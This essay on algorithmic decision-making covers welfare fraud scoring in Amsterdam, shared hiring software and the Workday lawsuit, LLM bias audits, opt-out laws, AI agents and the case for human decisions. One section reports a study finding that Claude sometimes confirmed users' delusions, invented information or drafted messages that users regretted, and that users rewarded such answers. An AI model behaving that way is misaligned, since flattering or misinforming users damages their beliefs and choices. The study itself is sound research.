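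In mid-2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the corrected model. It flagged more people than the caseworkers had, and its flags were hardly any more accurate. The bias had also reversed, with Smart Check now wrongly flagging Dutch applicants more often than foreigners, and women 22% more often than men. Lighthouse Reports suspects that the threshold was too low, because more than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people. That would explain the extra investigations but not the reversed bias. With so few applications, chance may account for part of the reversal.

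Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project in November 2023, although the project manager had wanted another year of testing. Groot Wassink said later that he would have found it very difficult to justify an algorithm with enormous bias. The figures that the city gave the journalists do not support the account on openresearch.amsterdam, the city's own research platform, that the pilot produced positive results and ended because of the city council's concerns.

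### When every employer uses the same system

A program could treat every group equally and still harm some individuals far more than recruiters deciding separately would. If ten employers each wrongly reject 20% of suitable applicants, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that a suitable applicant is rejected by all ten is 0.2 to the power of ten, or about one in ten million. If they all use one system with the same settings, the chance is 20%. Suitable applicants receive two wrongful rejections on average in both cases, and an audit of any single employer would find no difference. *Outcome homogenisation* is the rejection of the same people everywhere because many institutions use the same or similar systems.

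In *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), the philosophers Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue that an arbitrary decision by one employer usually wrongs nobody, but that shutting a person out of a whole field of work without good justification does wrong her. If a manager rejects an applicant's CV because of an ugly typeface, she misses out on one job. If a program rejects her everywhere for an equally poor reason, she loses access to the whole field. Discrimination law may not help her, since such a reason need not involve a protected group. Creel and Hellman suggest adding some randomness to these systems, so that different employers make mistakes about different people.

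Employers can lose as well. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan imagine two firms hiring in turn from the same applicants. Each firm can rank them with its own evaluators or with a more accurate shared algorithm. If both use the algorithm, the second firm has to take the algorithm's next choice, whereas an independent evaluator might have found a good applicant whom the algorithm underrated. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that each firm can have a reason to use the algorithm whatever the other does, even though the two would hire better people overall if neither used it.

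In actual labour markets, the share of suitable applicants rejected by every employer lies between one in ten million and 20%. Human mistakes are not independent, because many recruiters distrust the same gap in a CV. Employers that share software may also set different thresholds, switch off some features or ignore the results. If six of the ten employers shared a system and the other four made independent mistakes, all ten would reject one suitable applicant in 3,125.

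*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) examines tools that use another company's general-purpose language model to read CVs, score applicants and draw up shortlists. Two employers with different suppliers could therefore be relying on the same model without knowing it.

A shared system might be more accurate than the recruiters it replaces. If it wrongly rejected only 5% of suitable applicants, the average number of wrongful rejections each one received across the ten employers would fall by three-quarters, from two to 0.5. But one in 20 would be rejected by all ten employers, compared with almost nobody under separate recruiters. The shared system is therefore worse only if a tenth rejection does much more harm than a first, as it plainly does for someone who needs a job to pay the rent.

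### Mobley v. Workday

A lawsuit against Workday, which supplies recruitment software to employers across the United States, may show how much homogenisation there is in practice. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with disabilities, sued in 2023, saying he had applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using Workday's screening tools and got none. His main legal theory is *disparate impact*, under which a practice that disadvantages a protected group can be unlawful even if nobody meant to discriminate.

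Workday argued that applicants could not sue together because their qualifications differed and each employer used the tools in its own way. In *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025), Judge Rita Lin disagreed, at least for the early stage of the age claim. She treated the use of Workday's recommendation system as a single policy, since its effect on people over 40 was a question common to all of them. She did not find that the system discriminated. More than 15,000 people have since joined the case.

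Applicants get little help from the federal government in bringing such cases. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission had backed Mobley earlier, but Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* notes that in April 2025 President Trump ordered it and the Justice Department to stop enforcing disparate impact. The order does not prevent private lawsuits.

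In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked to represent much larger classes of applicants, covering race, sex and disability as well as age. According to lawyers on Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, the plaintiffs' experts say that rejections of Black applicants were more than 18 standard deviations from what would be expected, and rejections of women more than 15. The plaintiffs also point to rejections that arrived overnight or at weekends as a sign that no person had read the applications.

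A gap of eighteen standard deviations practically rules out chance, but the gap could still be small. With a million applicants in each group, rejection rates of 90% and 90.75% would differ by about eighteen standard deviations. The figure also does not show that the software caused the gap, because the employers' own recruiters could have produced it.

Workday challenged that weak point in two filings on 10 November, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). The company says that two different companies built the three disputed features, that each customer decides whether to switch them on, and that there is no evidence its AI scored most of the 15,000. It adds that the applicants describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled a feature as from nearly 500 that had not. This comparison is weaker than it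 sounds, because most applications for any job end in rejection or silence. A useful test would compare rejection rates for similar applicants with the feature on and off.

If Workday is right about the 112 employers, its software makes outcomes far less uniform than one would expect from its 11,500 customers. That would also make it harder for applicants to sue as a group. Judge Lin will hear both sides on 9 March 2027. If she breaks up the group of 15,000, its members could still sue individually, according to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026), but few people can afford to do that over a job they did not get.

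### Testing language models on job applications

Researchers can test a general-purpose language model without a court order by sending it the same CV under different names and comparing the scores. An, Huang and colleagues did this with about 361,000 CVs in *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (2025). The models scored women higher than equally qualified men, and Black men lower than others with similar CVs. At a typical cut-off, these differences would change someone's chance of being hired by about one to three percentage points.

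In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found that models that looked fair in a simple test became biased when the test included realistic details, such as a description of the company and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12%, and the models favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

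The two audits therefore reached opposite results for Black men. Newer models have replaced the ones they tested, so either result may no longer hold. But the audits do show that an employer learns little from a supplier's promise that the underlying model passed a bias test. The employer has to test the finished product with its own instructions and job descriptions, and test it again whenever the supplier changes the model.

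Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, tries to find the individual applicants whom a biased system has harmed. The method rescores each person as if they belonged to the favoured group and looks for decisions that change. On American census data, with high income standing in for a job offer, checking 5% of decisions found 55% of the people harmed. Choosing whom to check by group alone found 6%. The test is a little circular, because it counts people as harmed if the decision changes under the same kind of rescoring.

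Correcting the decisions narrowed the gap between groups, but not enough to satisfy the American *four-fifths rule*, under which a group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's. Education, working hours and other facts that seemed to measure merit were partly proxies for sex, race and age.

### Whether a program is easier to correct than people

Supporters of automation can also use these audits to argue their case. An auditor can give a program the same file a thousand times in an afternoon, changing only the name, but officials would notice the repetition. A correction to a program also applies to every later decision, whereas officials have to be persuaded one at a time. Karvonen and Marks edited the internal workings of several models and cut the bias to under 1% in most cases with little loss of performance, a result no training course for recruiters has matched.

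Amsterdam's caseworkers, the alternative to Smart Check, wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often than others. The city discovered this only because it wanted something to compare Smart Check with, and it went back to the same caseworkers when it stopped the pilot. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant quoted by the Pulitzer Center, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard, given that the city had made no systematic attempt to correct the human bias. The city promised a report on the subject but has postponed it several times.

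But being able to measure bias easily helps no one if the institution never does it. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run the code for testing whether its fraud model singled out vulnerable groups, and the French social security agency CNAF had never audited its model for bias. New York City has required employers to commission yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023, but a rejected applicant cannot learn from an audit that reports only selection rates whether the tool treated her unfairly.

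Corrections can also fail. Amsterdam's worked on old applications but failed on new ones, even though a capable team was watching closely. Biases also vary among officials and recruiters, so an applicant who meets a prejudiced recruiter may later meet a fair one. If many employers use the same biased program, she will face the same bias at each of them.

The argument for the program is therefore strongest where an institution tests it on live decisions, publishes the errors for each group, and measures its own staff in the same way. Amsterdam did most of this, and the results gave the city equally good reason to stop the program and to address errors by its own caseworkers.

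## Opting out of automation and delegating one's own choices

Some people would rather not have a program judge them, even if it is accurate and treats every group alike. Ruth Adler could not refuse the fraud program without giving up her benefit, while the man with the AI insurance assistant willingly let it choose for him. Laws on opting out address the kind of loss Ruth suffered but do little about his.

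### What a real opt-out needs

A person can refuse an automated decision only if she knows about it in advance, another person can make it about as well and as quickly as the program would, and she loses nothing by asking.

A prompt human decision is hard to guarantee. Suppose an agency lets claimants opt out of automation and employs enough officials to decide 20 claims a week. If 30 people a week opt out, the queue grows by ten every week, and after a year 520 people are waiting. Someone who joins it then will wait 26 weeks for an answer the program would have given overnight. The agency still offers a human decision, but only claimants with savings can afford to wait for one. The quality of human decisions may also fall, since an agency that automates 98% of its decisions has little reason to train good officials for the rest.

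Penalties for opting out can be subtle. A lender's staff may wonder what an applicant is hiding if she refuses a program that nearly everyone accepts. The lender might also charge her extra for an underwriter's time. A €40 charge is arguably fair, but at €1,000 hardly anyone could refuse the program. A job applicant gains little from opting out at one employer if all the others use the same software.

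### California's opt-out

California comes closest to a general right to refuse. The state's privacy agency, the CPPA, says in *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025) that businesses must comply with its rules on automated decisions from 1 January 2027, but the law firm Skadden (2025) gives the date as 1 April.

The rules cover technology that uses personal information to "replace or substantially replace human decisionmaking", as Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits* quotes them. They apply only when a business uses the technology for a significant decision, such as one about a loan, a home, a job, a college place or health care. Skadden notes that the final rules leave out advertising, which earlier drafts included. The rules bind larger companies and those that handle a lot of personal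 data, but not government agencies, so they would not help Ruth.

A covered business must tell people about the technology before using it and, as StateScoop reports, give them two ways to opt out. But it can avoid offering an opt-out in several situations:

- A person makes the decision, knows how to interpret the program's output, considers other relevant information and has the authority to change the result.
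- The business lets people appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision.
- The business uses the program only to assess applicants for jobs or courses, or only to allocate work and pay, and the program works as intended without unlawful discrimination.

The hiring exception is probably the most damaging. A rejected applicant may get neither an opt-out nor an appeal, and she has no practical way to find out whether the software discriminates.

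The notice must also explain what happens to people who opt out, according to the compliance company Secure Privacy. An applicant would then know about a 26-week queue but would still have to wait in it.

### Colorado's right to a review

Colorado lets people have a bad decision reviewed but doesn't let them refuse automation beforehand. Its 2024 AI law would have made companies assess their systems and guard against discrimination, but the state replaced it in May 2026, weeks before it was due to take effect (Morrison Foerster, 2026). In *Clock is ticking on Colorado’s new AI rules*, Luitel (2026), who builds compliance programmes, argues that the new version is more modest but keeps the rights that an ordinary person can use.

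Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers software that "materially influences" a decision, so it can apply even when an employee makes the final choice. A company that refuses someone must explain in plain language, within 30 days, what role the program played in the decision. The person can then correct wrong data and ask for meaningful human review. The reviewer must have the authority to override the decision, must consider the primary evidence, and must not default to the program's output.

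That is a demanding definition, but the company owes such a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". Colorado adopted rules on 19 November that explain the phrase, according to National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). The factors include the possible harm to the person, the cost of the review and whether qualified staff are available. A company that refuses a review must support its refusal with specific evidence, but a lender that has dismissed its underwriters could still truthfully cite a lack of qualified staff.

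People cannot sue under the act, so they depend on the state's attorney general to enforce it, and a federal court order currently prevents him from doing so. Elon Musk's company xAI challenged the 2024 law in April, and the order in that case also covers the act that replaced it. Luitel explains that the attorney general may not act on any violation that occurs before the court rules on xAI's request to block the law, or in the 14 days after the ruling. The new rights begin on 1 January 2027, but a company that ignores them in the first week will probably face no penalty.

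| | California | Colorado |
|---|---|---|
| Software covered | Replaces a human decision, or nearly so | Materially influences a decision |
| Right to refuse beforehand | Yes, with wide exceptions | No |
| Human review afterwards | If the business offers it in place of an opt-out | If commercially reasonable |
| State and local agencies | Not covered | Not covered, according to the state's Department of Law |

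The last entry for Colorado is odd, because the act lists public benefits among the decisions it covers. Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026) reports that the department only encourages governments to comply voluntarily. The act also excludes fraud prevention, so Ruth would have no rights under it for two reasons.

### Why few people opt out

Nobody can yet count opt-outs under California's rules, but research on defaults suggests there will be few. In 2001 the economists Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea studied an American company that had begun enrolling new employees in its pension plan unless they opted out. Participation was 86% among these employees and 49% among similar employees who had to sign up themselves. Both groups were free to join or stay out, and most people in the first group left things as they were.

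An applicant may also have no good reason to opt out before the decision, because she doesn't know whether a program or an underwriter would treat her better, and asking for the underwriter may mean a longer wait. Once she has been refused, she knows she needs help.

Appeals can help more wrongly refused applicants than opting out in advance. Suppose a program would wrongly refuse 50 of 1,000 loan applicants. If 2% of all applicants opt out without knowing who will be refused, about one of those 50 avoids a wrongful refusal. If 10 of the 50 instead appeal and a careful reviewer reverses 80% of their refusals, eight people get their loans.

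An appeal is still a poor substitute for an opt-out if the decision causes harm immediately, as it did to Ruth. The reviewer may also start from the program's refusal instead of the applicant's file. According to the law firm Seyfarth, Colorado's August draft addressed this by asking for reviewers who could work without the program's assistance where feasible. An appeal also comes too late for someone who objects to a program judging her at all. California lets the business choose whether to offer an opt-out or an appeal, although the applicant is the one who knows which she needs.

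### Switching off recommendations

Neither state's law gives people a way to turn off the software that chooses their videos and posts. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer at least one version of each recommendation system that does not rely on profiling. Since March 2022, China has also required companies to let users switch off personalised recommendations.

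This kind of opt-out is much cheaper to provide than a human decision, because a platform can show posts in date order without hiring anybody. But a company can still make the setting hard to find or keep. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court, in interim proceedings brought by the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, ordered Meta to make the opt-out easier to reach on Facebook and Instagram. It also ordered Meta to stop the apps from switching back to the profiled feed after a user had opted out.

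Some people who try an alternative to an algorithmic feed may not like it. Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023) moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 American election. These users spent much less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes did not change significantly. The drop in use could mean that they enjoyed the chronological feed less, or that the usual feed had kept them scrolling for longer than they wanted.

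### Assistance, persuasion and substitution

A recommendation feed influences a person's own choices without making decisions about him. Software can take part in someone's choice in several ways. An insurance assistant *assists* a customer if it lists 12 policies with their prices and exclusions and leaves him to pick one. It *persuades* him if it puts one policy at the top and labels it as the one people like him prefer. It *substitutes* its choice for his if it buys the policy. The boundaries between these are loose, because a customer who always takes the top policy is hardly making his own choice.

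The legal scholar Karen Yeung introduced the term *hypernudge* in 2017 for a particularly powerful kind of persuasion. An ordinary nudge steers people without forbidding anything or changing the price much, as when a canteen puts fruit at eye level for every customer. A hypernudge uses data about a person to arrange their options, and keeps updating those options as the person responds.

Suppose the man ignores the cheapest policy on an insurance website but lingers over one that covers phones. On his next visit, the site lists phone cover first. He leaves again, so the site shows him a countdown, then a discount. When the discount works, the site starts showing it to similar customers. He could have bought any of the 12 policies throughout.

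Yeung argued that consent gives people little protection here, because they cannot foresee what a company will infer from their data or how it will rearrange their options later. This is a good objection to relying on a single "I agree" button, but it does not show how strong the influence is, or that it is harmful. A man whose page is rearranged to show him phone insurance may want it, in which case the change has saved him time. Whether the influence harms him depends largely on whether the company tunes the site to find policies that suit him or ones that pay it more commission.

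### What people hand over to Claude

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs that an AI assistant was displacing people's own judgement. They analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic.

A small model first filtered out conversations with almost no relevance to the question, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for their potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Anthropic reports the rates of severe cases in its summary.

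| What could be distorted | What a severe case looks like | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Claude confirms a delusion or invents information | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | The user systematically leaves moral judgement to Claude | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | 1 in 6,000 |

Mild cases were far more common, occurring in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations for each type. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with under 1% of those about software development. Claude often wrote complete messages to a partner or relative, which the user appeared to send unchanged.

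These ratings measure the potential for harm, and evidence of actual harm was rarer. About 270 conversations (0.018%) showed signs that someone had acted against their own values. Some users regretted messages that Claude had written, saying things like "it wasn't me". The true number may well be higher, because people do not always come back to tell a chatbot what they regret. But people also regret messages they wrote themselves or with a friend's help, and the study had no such group for comparison.

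Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a thumbs-up more often than average. Ratings fell below average when users seemed to have acted against their values, but users who had adopted false beliefs remained satisfied. A company that trains its assistant on immediate ratings could therefore reward answers that people later regret. The researchers also tested one of the models Anthropic uses to predict which answers people prefer. Selecting answers with it neither reduced the problem nor made it much worse.

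In the rated conversations, the potential for distortion rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not say why, and a change in who leaves ratings may explain some of the rise.

The classification deserves some caution because Claude was rating conversations with Claude. The researchers report that over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but with only four levels that is a lenient test, since rating a severe case as moderate counts as a success. The study also covers one company's users and models that are now a year old. Still, it is much better evidence than anecdotes, and it weakens the view that AI manipulates passive users, since, as Anthropic points out, people usually asked Claude to judge or decide for them and it complied.

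### What a personal agent may do

Those users still had to send Claude's messages themselves, but a personal agent can also send messages for its user. OpenAI introduced its agents, called Dots, in September 2026 and opened them to subscribers paying US$20 a month on 2 December, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants to Connect Dots AI Agent to New Users* (2026). A Dot runs day and night on its own cloud computer. It can book restaurants, order groceries and draft emails through the services a user connects, according to RTTNews' *OpenAI Expands Dots AI To ChatGPT Plus With New Automation* (2026).

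A Dot can also start work that nobody asked for. In an example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a Dot finds that a television its user bought a few weeks ago is now US$300 cheaper, checks the shop's price-match policy, and begins a refund request once the user approves.

Users of Dots, OpenAI's personal agents, decide which apps to connect and can write their own rules about what needs approval. Dots also have built-in rules for when to ask, and when they do background research unprompted, they can read from connected apps but not send messages or change anything, according to Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents*. Users must approve each purchase through ChatGPT Wallet, OpenAI's payment feature, with a check such as a fingerprint or face scan (Engadget's *You can now tempt fate and give your banking information to ChatGPT* (2026)). A Dot can also make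 approved purchases with cards saved on shops' websites, so Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot* recommends telling it that a budget is not permission to spend.

The user formally keeps every important choice, but in practice he does the same job as the officials who review a program's recommendations. If a Dot compares 40 televisions and shows him one, he decides whether to buy it but never considers the other 39. A fingerprint check protects him well against a fraudulent or absurd purchase, but poorly against a mediocre choice.

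Users will probably have to approve less over time. OpenAI says that Dots have become less likely to ask again for permission a user has already given. The company also plans to let users set spending limits and approve certain purchases in advance, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop for you*. A Dot could then buy things unless its user stopped it, which seems fine for washing powder but riskier for health insurance.

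So far, AI agents do little of people's shopping. The Indian Express reports that Meta's agent, Muse, has more than 10 million users, but that Uber and the delivery company DoorDash have received relatively few orders from agents. Some companies, including Amazon and Delta, do not let outside agents buy from them.

Agents could also give people back some control. An agent could read the privacy notices that most people skip, find the opt-out links and send the requests. For someone too ill to spend a morning on forms, delegating may be the only practical way to exercise their rights.

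### When delegation is a free choice

People have always delegated choices, whether by hiring accountants or by letting friends pick the restaurant. Someone who hates comparing insurance policies saves time by delegating the job, and if they do so voluntarily, it is not obvious that they have lost any choice. Sharma and colleagues accept much of this. They argue that deferring to someone is harmless if the results fit one's own values, and that a driver with GPS loses no power by being unable to navigate by the stars.

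But the man's agreement means little unless he knows what he is agreeing to. He should know which insurers the assistant leaves out and whether anyone pays for a place on its list. OpenAI takes no cut of Wallet purchases for now, and users would need to know if that changed. A narrow permission such as "Renew this policy if the price rises by less than 5%" describes a choice he has already made, but "look after my insurance" covers choices he has not yet thought about. The ratings of Claude's conversations are another reason for caution, because people may approve of an answer and later regret acting on it.

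He should also be able to change his mind. Cancelling a subscription is easy, but he may find that he can no longer do the job well himself. Several studies suggest that this risk is real:

- Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave nearly a thousand Turkish secondary-school students different kinds of help with mathematics. Those with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better in practice than students without one, but 17% worse in a later exam without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm.
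- Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026) had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar coding library. Those with AI help averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without, and were not significantly faster.
- Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied Polish doctors who had begun using AI in some colonoscopies. In the ones they did without it, the share of patients in whom they found precancerous growths fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

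The students and programmers were learning something new, so their results show that people failed to gain skills. Only the Polish study suggests that experts lost a skill they already had. It was not a randomised trial, so changes in patients or workload may explain part of the fall. None of the three studies tested whether people become worse at knowing what they want, but someone who has never learned to compare policies will struggle to notice when their assistant picks a bad one.

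Competition can make it expensive to refuse a technology even if nobody is forced to use it. Suppose ten equally good freelancers each send ten bids a week for ten jobs, and each wins one job on average. Nine of them get agents that send 50 bids each. The tenth still writes ten by hand. Her bids are now 10 of 460, so she can expect about one job every five weeks. If she gets an agent too, everyone is back to one job a week. Each of them chose freely, but together they win no more work than before, and the tenth freelancer could not afford to refuse.

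The same was true of email, and few people consider that a loss of autonomy. The freelancers lose little by handing over the chore of filling in forms, but they may care a good deal about choosing which clients to approach and how to describe their own work. Sharma and colleagues worry that teams of people and AI could win business because they are cheaper, even when their work reflects human values less well, and others extend this concern to whole societies. A limit of ten bids a week for everyone on the job site would help the tenth freelancer, but a personal right to opt out would not, since she is already free to refuse.

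## Is there a right to a human decision?

Laws that let people refuse automation, or have a person review its results, assume that a human decision is worth having. That assumption is easy to defend if the program is bad, but harder if the program explains its results and rarely makes mistakes, as in the version of Ruth Adler's case in which she really was hiding income.

### Five arguments for a human decider

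The five arguments for human decision-making each combine a claim about what institutions owe people with a claim about what programs cannot do.

| Argument | What institutions owe people | Why a program falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Dignity | Not to handle a person only as a data profile | It has nothing but the profile |
| Individual justice | To judge each case on its own merits | It applies rules that people wrote, or it learned, before the case arose |
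| Answerability | Someone who can give reasons and take the blame | Nobody can hold it responsible |
| Mercy | A chance of leniency that the rules do not require | It cannot choose to forgive |
| Democratic legitimacy | Public decisions that people can understand and take part in | Reliance on it leaves less room for both |

A human could decide every case or only hear appeals. Appeals cost far less, so it matters which of the two each argument supports.

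### Dignity

In 1990, the European Commission worried about decisions based on a "data shadow", and critics still raise this objection. *Personal Data as a Human Right* (Alvarez-Pallete, Calderón and colleagues, 2026) criticises a digital economy that reduces people to data points so that companies can predict and control them. It proposes firm limits on high-stakes automation that would apply even if a person had nominally consented.

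This argument gives the strongest support for requiring a human in every case. If a program wrongs Ruth by cutting off her income using only her file, a conversation three weeks later comes too late to prevent the wrong. But a program that approves her claim overnight also uses only her file, and hardly anyone would call that an insult. A defender can reply that an institution must show more respect when it takes something away. That is reasonable, but it limits the right to refusals and penalties, and probably to serious ones, since few people want a hearing over a library fine.

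The argument also assumes that human decision-makers look beyond the file, but the Cigna doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on each claim did not open it.

### Individual justice

Suppose an agency cuts the benefit of anyone who misses an appointment, unless the reason is on a list of accepted excuses. The list includes the claimant's own illness but not her child's. A mother who missed her appointment because she was in hospital with her sick child would lose her benefit, though whoever wrote the list would surely have excused her. An official with discretion could make an exception for her.

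Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, argues that only human judgement can meaningfully provide the kind of justice that assesses a case on its merits without generalising from earlier ones. Geddes (2022), in *The Death of the Legal Subject*, similarly argues that predictive algorithms in courts get their authority from patterns in a population, while the law has traditionally relied on careful evaluation of the individual. Solove and Matsumi (2024) add that automation can change the nature of a decision, because programs tend to rely on what institutions can count and leave out the rest.

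An appeal would be enough for the mother, who knows what the list left out, provided she keeps her benefit until someone hears her appeal. An appeal helps less when the person doesn't know which fact matters, whereas an official might discover it by talking to her.

Binns also warns that institutions may distribute human judgement unequally. An employer might have managers read every application for its graduate scheme but let software alone reject warehouse applicants. Even if both groups faced the same error rate, the warehouse applicants could complain that nobody had considered them.

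The argument that programs cannot make such decisions is weaker than it used to be. Solove and Matsumi thought algorithms were not yet ready for the moral and emotional side of decisions about people, and might never be. A form with fixed fields has no place to record the children's ward, but a current language model can read the mother's letter and point out the gap in the list. An agency would still have to permit the model to depart from the list, but it could do so. Someone who objects to that must argue that only a person should make exceptions, even if a machine would make the same ones.

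### Answerability and mercy

A program can print reasons, but nobody can discipline it or vote it out. This is a good argument for making a person responsible for its decisions, though that person need not decide each case. The director who chose the threshold of 70 can defend it, and a reviewer can explain to Ruth how it applied to her. Having an official decide every case might only give the director someone else to blame.

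Mercy is leniency towards a person who deserves a penalty under the rules. If Ruth did hide income, an official might still waive her penalty because she had spent the money on her mother's funeral. Mercy comes after the ordinary decision, so the argument from mercy supports a right to a human decision only on appeal.

In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the American legal scholar Aziz Huq objects that mercy is a poor basis for a right because nobody is entitled to it. But a prisoner with no right to a pardon can still have a right to ask for one, and asking is pointless unless somebody has the power to grant it. A program that waived one in twenty penalties at random would spare some people without showing them mercy.

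### Democratic legitimacy

The philosopher John Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy*, uses "algocracy" for a system of government organised around algorithms. He does not mean that computers seize power. His argument is short:

1. Legitimate public decision-making must allow people to take part in it and understand it.
2. Growing reliance on algorithms limits how far they can do either.
3. So this reliance threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

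Danaher compares the change to an Amazon warehouse in which software stores each new item wherever there is space, so that very different products end up side by side. The warehouse wastes less and works faster, but the staff cannot find anything without the software. Danaher fears that governments will adopt algorithms for equally good reasons and end up with procedures that nobody can understand. If a program picks out likely tax evaders, he thinks taxpayers must be able to examine and criticise the factors it uses, not just be told that it does this.

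Danaher doubts that human review would solve the problem. Reviewers cannot check a system that nobody can interpret. If only experts can interpret it, citizens and courts have to trust them, which gives a small elite the power that democracy is supposed to spread. His argument therefore supports using systems that ordinary people can examine, and perhaps giving up some that they cannot, rather than requiring a human decision in every case or on appeal. He hesitates even to give up those systems, because algorithms can catch tax evasion that understaffed agencies miss, and careful designers might make them less biased than officials.

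Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, replies that opacity undermines a government's legitimacy only when it leads to other wrongs, such as rulers violating their duties to the public. Algorithms do not seem to have such duties, so Volkov thinks critics need a new argument. But the agency that uses the algorithm does have them, and in the case of Robodebt, the department left the formula out of its letters even though it was simple.

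### Huq's case against a general right

Huq considers government decisions to give individuals benefits or use coercion against them, where there is enough past data to make useful predictions. He finds that none of the usual arguments supports a general right to a human decision, even in those cases.

On dignity, he questions whether people treat us with more respect than machines do. A welfare claimant may have to discuss her failings with a powerful stranger who dislikes her, and she might prefer an impersonal program. This is a fair concern about actual welfare offices. Defenders of a right to a human decision can still say that claimants are entitled to a decent hearing, but they must then explain how overworked offices would provide one.

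Huq's most important argument is that human review can introduce mistakes as well as correct them. Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her, and the error came to light only because one conscientious person looked into it. But Huq points out that people with bad claims will also appeal, and that some will win. In Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong?*, he imagines wealthy parents challenging low grades that their children deserved. If the reviewers give in, the total number of wrong grades rises.

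He also cites American federal sentencing. Judges once had to follow guidelines that worked like a simple algorithm, until the Supreme Court gave them more freedom in 2005. Differences between judges' sentences then grew sharply, almost doubling in some places, and some studies found that racial disparities grew too. This is good evidence that discretion makes sentences less consistent, but it doesn't show which sentences were just, because judges can consistently apply a guideline that is too harsh.

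Huq concedes a little more about blame. Suppose 95% of people with deposits like Ruth's are cheating. That may be a good reason to investigate her account, but if the agency penalised everyone with such a deposit, honest people would get the same penalty as cheats, so the penalty wouldn't deter any of them from cheating. Huq treats this loss of deterrence as the state's problem, not the individual's. Ruth could reasonably disagree, since she would be penalised for what other people had done.

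He suggests a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead of a human one, which people could enforce in court. The program would have to avoid flawed training data, meet the usual performance standards, and respect due process, privacy and equality. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* supports the general idea that people should demand better decisions, whether people or machines make them.

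One lawsuit under Huq's right could correct thousands of decisions, but it might not help a person harmed by a good system's mistake. Huq accepts this because a mistake alone does not prove that anyone acted wrongly, and even criminal courts tolerate some risk of convicting the innocent. But accepting in advance that a system will make mistakes is different from refusing to correct one when the victim points it out.

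He would not let machines make ethical judgements or decide cases where there is nothing sensible to predict, such as employees' performance in a job where no measure tracks it. Many benefit rules depend on words like "reasonable" or "suitable", so his view might leave people much of the work of deciding benefits.

### How well people decide

Huq's argument is strongest if human decision-makers are inconsistent, and in criminal justice they often are. The economist Sendhil Mullainathan and a co-author describe courts where judges vary widely in how they treat the same type of defendant, and where even the same judge varies from day to day.

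Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, tested whether an algorithm could do better than judges at deciding who should wait in jail for trial. In one simulation, following the algorithm's predictions could cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime. Racial disparities could fall at the same time. Judges had released nearly half of the defendants whom the algorithm rated riskiest.

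As in the Wisconsin bail trial, the researchers could not know what jailed defendants would have done if released. The judge may also have noticed something missing from the data, such as a threat made in court, so a jailed defendant could be more dangerous than a released one with the same record.

Kleinberg and colleagues used the fact that courts assigned cases to judges more or less at random, and that some judges were stricter than others. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, and those 90 commit 18 crimes. A strict judge releases 80 of a similar 100, and those 80 commit 15. The researchers know how all 90 defendants released by the lenient judge behaved, so they can let the algorithm choose ten of them to jail and count the crimes committed by the other 80. If there are 11, the algorithm chose better than the strict judge, and the researchers did not have to guess how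 anyone in jail would have behaved.

This method works only for people whom a lenient judge released. To estimate what would happen if the algorithm ranked every defendant, the researchers had to make assumptions about those whom even lenient judges jailed. They also calculated a worst case in which all of those jailed defendants would have committed crimes if released. Judges may have other aims, such as preventing violence in particular, but violent crime also fell in the simulation.

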